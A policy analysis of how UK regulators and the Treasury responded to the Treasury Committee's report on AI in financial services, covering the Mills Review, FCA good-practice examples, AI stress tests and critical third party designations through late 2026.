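Other work looked at the whole financial system. The FPC was monitoring AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber attacks. The AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA had set up with industry in May 2025, was studying supplier concentration, explainability, the spread of market shocks, and new uses in lending and trading. The Stack reported that at a December meeting the consortium's members acknowledged a growing reliance on a few AI providers but did not identify a way to overcome it.

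Much of this list consists of surveys, meetings and analysis, which are consistent with the committee's criticism. Breeden kept the existing rules and promised to act "when justified". That is prudent preparation, rather than waiting, only if problems develop slowly enough for the Bank to spot them early.

Breeden's best evidence that the Bank still had time was the FPC's April 2026 assessment that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI, or agentic AI that can act by itself, "in a manner that would present systemic risk". She added that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and that the FPC had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

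This finding does not refute the committee's case, because a lending model could treat thousands of people unfairly without endangering any bank. The finding also covers only financial firms' own use of AI, not its use against them by others. In the week of the replies, major British banks were in talks with regulators and security organisations about Anthropic's new model, Mythos, which had found decades-old software vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*.

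Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, and described three pieces of work:

- The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, including the effects of a fall in AI-related asset prices. The results would feed into its wider stress testing and system-wide exercises.
- It was working to add AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of the financial sector.
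- With foreign counterparts, it was developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd.

The simulations were the work most directly relevant to the danger that Jonathan Hall of the FPC had described to the MPs. Researchers can vary the agents and the market conditions to see when the agents begin to sell together. Breeden said the work could also explore changing the agents' objective functions, the goals their designers give them, so that the agents take account of public policy aims as well as profit. She was describing simulations, although Computer Weekly reported the work as a plan to test agents "in financial trading markets".

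This work fell short of the AI stress test the committee had asked for. In a stress test, firms work through a severe scenario and report what they would lose or do. In scenario analysis, the Bank's own staff can work out the possible outcomes, which helps them design a test but does not show whether a particular bank is ready. Breeden did not promise to run a dedicated AI test or give a date for one. The Bank therefore accepted the recommendation in part, agreeing to the idea and some of the work.

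The committee had also asked the FPC to monitor progress on critical third parties and, if needed, to use its power to make a formal recommendation to the Treasury, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. Breeden promised the monitoring but did not mention the power. The FPC therefore kept its strongest way to press the Treasury to act faster in reserve, and did not say what delay would justify using it.

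### The replies from the FCA and the Treasury

The FCA said it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI was "unique in the foundational change it is driving at pace". In 2024 it had defended its existing rules partly by arguing that many AI risks were not unique to AI. The two arguments are compatible, since a familiar risk such as biased lending can come from an unfamiliar and fast-changing system. But the FCA had now used both AI's novelty and the familiarity of its risks to support the same policy.

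The FCA also pointed to a year of discussions with industry, its testing programmes and its 2024 AI Update, according to Regulation Tomorrow. City AM lists NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows among the firms that joined AI Live Testing in December 2025. The Update helped the FCA's case less, because it was already nearly two years old when the committee concluded that firms had "little practical clarity" about the rules.

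The FCA did agree to share examples of best practice. An executive could learn from these how another bank tests a credit model, but not the minimum that would count as reasonable steps. The examples were narrower than the comprehensive guidance the committee wanted, so this recommendation too was partly accepted. For longer-term questions, the FCA pointed to the Mills Review, its new study of AI's effect on retail finance.

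The FCA welcomed the government's plan to bring chatbots within the Online Safety Act and said it would work with Ofcom, the communications regulator. The plan addressed a risk for which the committee had made no specific recommendation, but it would not by itself make a chatbot's suggestions regulated financial advice.

The Treasury said that existing rules already required firms to manage AI risks, and that it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost. It had expressed a similar view in the House of Lords while still considering the report. The government's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services*, describes the framework as "capable of ensuring the effective regulation of the use of AI" and says the regulators agreed.

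On critical third parties, Rigby wrote that officials were gathering evidence on "a number of potential designations" and that she expected to make initial decisions in 2026. This only partly met the demand of the MPs, who wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year. Rigby did not name a supplier, give a number or say whether any AI company was under consideration. Her reply added little to what she had told the committee in November 2025, when she said to expect a first designation within a year.

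Hillier similarly distinguished between the authorities, saying the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". She cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was moving, and complained that the powers over suppliers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable".

### Flexible rules or unclear ones

The best argument for the existing approach was that detailed rules go out of date quickly. HFW quoted the International Regulatory Strategy Group, a finance industry body, which warned that prescriptive rules might be "out of date by the time they are written". For example, a rule written for chatbots that answer questions might not cover an AI agent that moves a customer's savings between accounts, but the Consumer Duty applies to both. The FCA had told Reuters in late 2025 that banks' race to adopt such agents was creating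 new risks for retail customers. HFW also cited the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, in support of flexible rules based on outcomes. But the OECD goes on to say in the same passage that governments should review and adapt their frameworks, which the committee could equally have cited.

The committee's supporters replied that flexible rules leave each firm to work out the details. The MPs had heard that fear of being held accountable was having a "chilling effect" on high-end uses of AI. Mitton and Smith agreed that the need to show understanding and control of a model could be holding back responsible deployment. It is unclear from the Bank's survey whether this is true. Three quarters of respondents used AI, so the rules had not stopped general adoption, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Firms may have held back from more advanced uses because the rules were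 unclear, or because the technology was not yet good enough.

The committee also argued that unclear rules expose consumers to harm. This is in some tension with the first claim, because a bank that avoids using an AI system cannot harm anyone with it. Both claims can be true if firms respond differently to unclear rules. A cautious lender might decide not to use a useful model, while a less careful one uses a worse model with its customers. Clearer guidance could then encourage the cautious lender to use its model and restrain the less careful one.

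The argument that rules become outdated is also weaker against guidance than against legislation, because the FCA can revise its guidance without waiting for Parliament. The committee accepted that prescriptive regulation is difficult when technology moves quickly. Linklaters' objection still has some merit, since firms that treat guidance as binding may copy an FCA example even when it does not suit their customers.

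## What was done about each recommendation by December 2026

The FCA agreed in April 2026 to share examples of good practice and published them on 19 October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline for guidance. HM Treasury designated four critical third parties in July and five more in November, but none of the nine is solely an AI developer. The Bank of England accepted in April that stress tests were valuable but did not set a date for an AI-specific one.

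### The Mills Review

Before it published the examples, the FCA received a much broader study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the study. The FCA launched it on 27 January and published it on 6 July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presented the study as following the MPs' criticism. But *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) dates the start of his work to late 2025, so the committee's report probably did not prompt it.

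Mills received 140 written submissions, and a polling company surveyed more than 5,000 consumers for him. A fifth said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they had set, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults. The products were hypothetical, so this shows interest more than future behaviour. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Few people realised that they would have no formal route to redress, a risk the committee had described but not measured.

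Mills organised the review around a five-level scale of autonomy, based on what is left for the human to do:

| Human's role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Compares savings products using the person's preferences |
| Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the person | Builds a plan for switching products |
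| Approver | Acts once the person signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Carries out approved actions and logs them |

He concluded that existing rules work well at the first three levels but are harder to apply at the last two. If a savings app recommends an account and the customer opens it, the customer has made a decision that both sides can refer to later. But if an agent moves the money every week under a permission given a year earlier, it is much harder to say what the customer consented to, or who should pay when a transfer goes wrong.

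Mills found the regulatory framework sound. He is not a neutral judge of it, since he worked for the FCA and was "proud to help build" its approach through the Consumer Duty. But the people he consulted mostly agreed with him. They wanted to know how the rules applied to AI, and no firm asked him to change the accountability model for senior managers. The law firm A&O Shearman told clients in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules would stay as they were, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

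On accountability, Mills came close to the committee's view. He accepted that it becomes harder for executives to show they took reasonable steps when a system acts more independently and relies on other companies' models. He also suggested that the FCA should expect firms to monitor a system in use, keep testing it after launch, have controls that detect when it strays outside set limits, and act on what they find.

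If a supplier updates a credit model after a lender has tested it, and the model then starts refusing more self-employed applicants, a single test before launch would miss the change, but continuous monitoring might catch it. Mills's advice is more specific than that of David Geale of the FCA, who told the MPs that managers should measure results and correct them. But Mills was advising the FCA, and firms do not have to follow his advice unless the FCA adopts it.

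### What Mills recommended beyond the committee's report

Mills made seven recommendations, several of which address risks that the MPs had proposed no remedy for. He recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose AI tools, including chatbots, that fall outside the regulatory perimeter. The review would look at how people use them for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and at when a conversation becomes regulated advice or a financial promotion. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or make no change.

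Mills says the FCA "should consider" carrying out this review and leaves the decision to the FCA's board and executives. A&O Shearman reported more firmly that the FCA "will" carry it out within three to six months. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and said the recommendations built on work already under way, but did not commit the FCA to any of them. Under Mills's timetable, the review would finish by early January 2027.

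Mills also recommended that the FCA's AI Lab assess models itself, so that the regulator would not have to rely solely on firms' and developers' own assessments. He further recommended that the FCA use AI to look for patterns across many firms. If a widely used credit model changes, each lender may notice only a slight rise in refusals, but a regulator with data from all of them could see that one model was responsible.

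Mills also suggested a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money. It might reach some people who cannot afford advice, but it would not help high-risk customers whom insurers refuse to cover.

Mills proposed common standards for AI agents, covering how a customer authorises an agent, how a bank identifies it and who is liable for its mistakes. He preferred to develop them through Open Finance, the project to let customers share their financial data between providers, but acknowledged that agents could spread before the standards were ready.

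The remaining two recommendations were that regulators coordinate more closely and that the FCA monitor the move towards autonomous systems and adapt its frameworks as needed.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA ruled out new AI rules while preparing its examples. In June the trade publication FOW (2026) quoted an FCA blog post saying "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI". The FCA was asking firms how they oversee AI systems, monitor outcomes, explain decisions and treat vulnerable customers fairly. These topics overlap heavily with the committee's concerns about opaque and biased decisions.

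The result was *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. The FCA drew the examples from discussions with industry, its supervision of firms, and its AI Lab. The supervisory material is valuable because it can include firms that would not have volunteered for testing. The FCA last updated the page on 1 December.

Prickett (2026), in *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*, picked out consumer outcomes and resilience as the report's main messages for firms. The consultancy Broadstone stressed that existing obligations still apply to firms that use AI (*FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Actuarial Post). Latham & Watkins described the report as guidance to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA classes it as "good and poor practice".

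That difference matters to senior managers because examples do not set a minimum standard. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued a month after publication that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Rundle is a partner at a law firm that advises on these rules, and lawyers tend to want more certainty than a regulator will give. But the committee had also asked the FCA to close that gap.

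The industry had disagreed about how far the FCA should go in clarifying its rules. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, from the lobby group TheCityUK, reports that the group's members wanted clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some favoured non-binding examples based on scenarios. Others wanted the FCA to clarify only well-evidenced problems, and feared that anything more would "harden into de facto prescriptive rules". Examples of good and poor practice suit the first group and should not worry the second much.

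The committee had asked for comprehensive and practical guidance. The FCA met the deadline, and the real examples it gave are practical. But they are hard to call comprehensive if a specialist lawyer could read them and still not know what the regulator expects of an executive. The recommendation was therefore largely met on consumer protection but only partly met on individual accountability.

In late November, the FCA added to the examples with a web page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. This is a wider audience than the committee had in mind, and it includes companies that may be outside the regulatory perimeter. The FCA's powers to enforce its expectations are much weaker for companies that don't carry on an activity it regulates.

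### Stress tests

Progress on stress tests is harder to judge. In April the Bank described scenario analysis, cyber exercises and simulations of AI trading agents, all of which could feed into a stress test. To meet the recommendation, the Bank and the FCA would have to put an AI scenario to firms and collect their answers. They might, for example, ask asset managers to assume that widely used trading models all start selling government bonds on the same morning. Each firm would work out its losses and say what it would sell next. The Bank would then add up the responses to see whether the firms' combined sales would push bond prices down further.

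The Mills Review's seven headline recommendations do not include a stress test. The review did propose that the authorities consider a joint plan for AI incidents that hit many firms at once, setting out who is in charge, when to escalate and how to communicate. They would rehearse the plan through scenario exercises, with foreign regulators where relevant. Such a rehearsal would be useful if a major model provider suffered an outage or a security breach, a scenario closer to the "widespread AI outage" that Hillier spoke of than to the market shock in the committee's text.

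Mills also described a danger that the MPs had not considered. If enough customers let AI agents manage their savings, the agents could keep moving money to whichever account paid the most interest. He thought this could, in theory, change how firms price savings and insurance. A bank that relies on customers leaving their deposits in place could also lose funding much faster than it had planned for. A thorough AI stress test would therefore have to cover ordinary savings accounts as well as trading desks.

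He was more cautious about modelling the whole financial system with AI so that regulators could test changes in advance, which he thought was further off. The authorities can start without such a model by writing a plausible scenario and asking firms to work through it, as the Bank did in the system-wide exercise that Jonathan Hall described to the committee. The clearest sign that the Bank had gone beyond its April commitments would be if it set a date for an exercise and named the types of firm involved.

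### Nine critical third parties

HM Treasury announced the first critical third party designations on 10 July in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). They took effect three days later and covered Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the designations followed the committee's report, but they were already planned before it. Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025) reported in November 2025 that Lucy Rigby expected the first within a year. The committee's report may have made it harder for the Treasury to miss that date.

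Rachel Blake was Economic Secretary when Rigby's forecast came true in July. Rigby had become chief secretary to the Treasury in May, and she returned to her old job later in July under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Lucy Rigby Returns as City Minister in Treasury Reshuffle* (Holloway, 2026) gives the date of her return as 21 July, while Investment Week's *Lucy Rigby re-appointed as City minister in Burnham government* (2026) gives it as 22 July.

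Blake explained the decision in a letter that the committee published on 14 July. According to Beyond the Vote, Blake wrote that designation implied no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services. The Treasury meant to keep the list short but add to it over time.

The Treasury designated five more companies as critical third parties on 17 November: BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 UK (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These are specialist suppliers to finance, so the second round went beyond the cloud providers that had dominated the inquiry. BlackRock, better known as an asset manager, provides other institutions with Aladdin, a platform for managing investments. Form3 runs payments technology across several cloud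 companies so that a failure at one should not stop payments.

According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the three regulators oversee only the resilience of these companies' critical services to UK finance, which is not the same as authorising the companies. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements, but regulators can now ask Amazon directly how far its services to British banks depend on a site such as the one in Virginia where the October 2025 outage began.

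The regulators were still working out how to pay for the oversight of cloud providers. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they were taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Are AI models covered?

The committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI providers as well as cloud companies. Hillier wrote to six technology companies in 2025. The Treasury has designated the relevant businesses of three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

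The July announcement did not mention AI or list the services under oversight. The three designated companies that Hillier wrote to all sell access to AI models through their cloud platforms. If a bank uses a model this way, the regulators can examine whether the underlying cloud service would survive a fault, but it is less clear whether they can examine the model itself. Even if they can, the regime is designed to keep services running, and a model that runs without faults could still refuse loans unfairly.

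There is a reasonable case for waiting to designate an AI developer. The Treasury has to show that a failure could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it, and a bank may be able to switch to another model or go back to using staff. Either becomes harder once AI is built into important systems, so the case for waiting depends on up-to-date evidence of how firms use it. The Bank of England and the FCA ran a fourth survey of AI in UK finance in 2026.

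Mills cites a 2026 global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI and 40% had reached more advanced stages. More than half of industry respondents were piloting or using AI agents, which can act by themselves, though mostly for limited tasks and under human oversight. A global sample cannot give a precise figure for Britain, but it suggests that the FPC's reassurance of April 2026, which was based on low adoption of such systems, needs regular checking.

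Mills thought the critical third parties regime might prove too narrow, because it deals only with systemic problems. He recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers under that regime, and for direct powers under the laws on digital markets and on designated financial activities. These powers might let the FCA act against an AI company whose product harmed many consumers but did not endanger the financial system.

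### The argument over an AI bill

Some of those powers would need new legislation, and the government was not in a hurry to legislate on AI. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. In a speech on 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always remain in control of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

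For finance, this left the pro-innovation approach in place. Mills had argued that without an AI regulator or a general AI law, Britain's existing regulators had to coordinate closely, since one AI product can raise questions of financial conduct, data protection and competition at once. An international agreement on human control would deal mainly with the most powerful systems. A lender deciding how often to test its credit model would still need guidance from the FCA.
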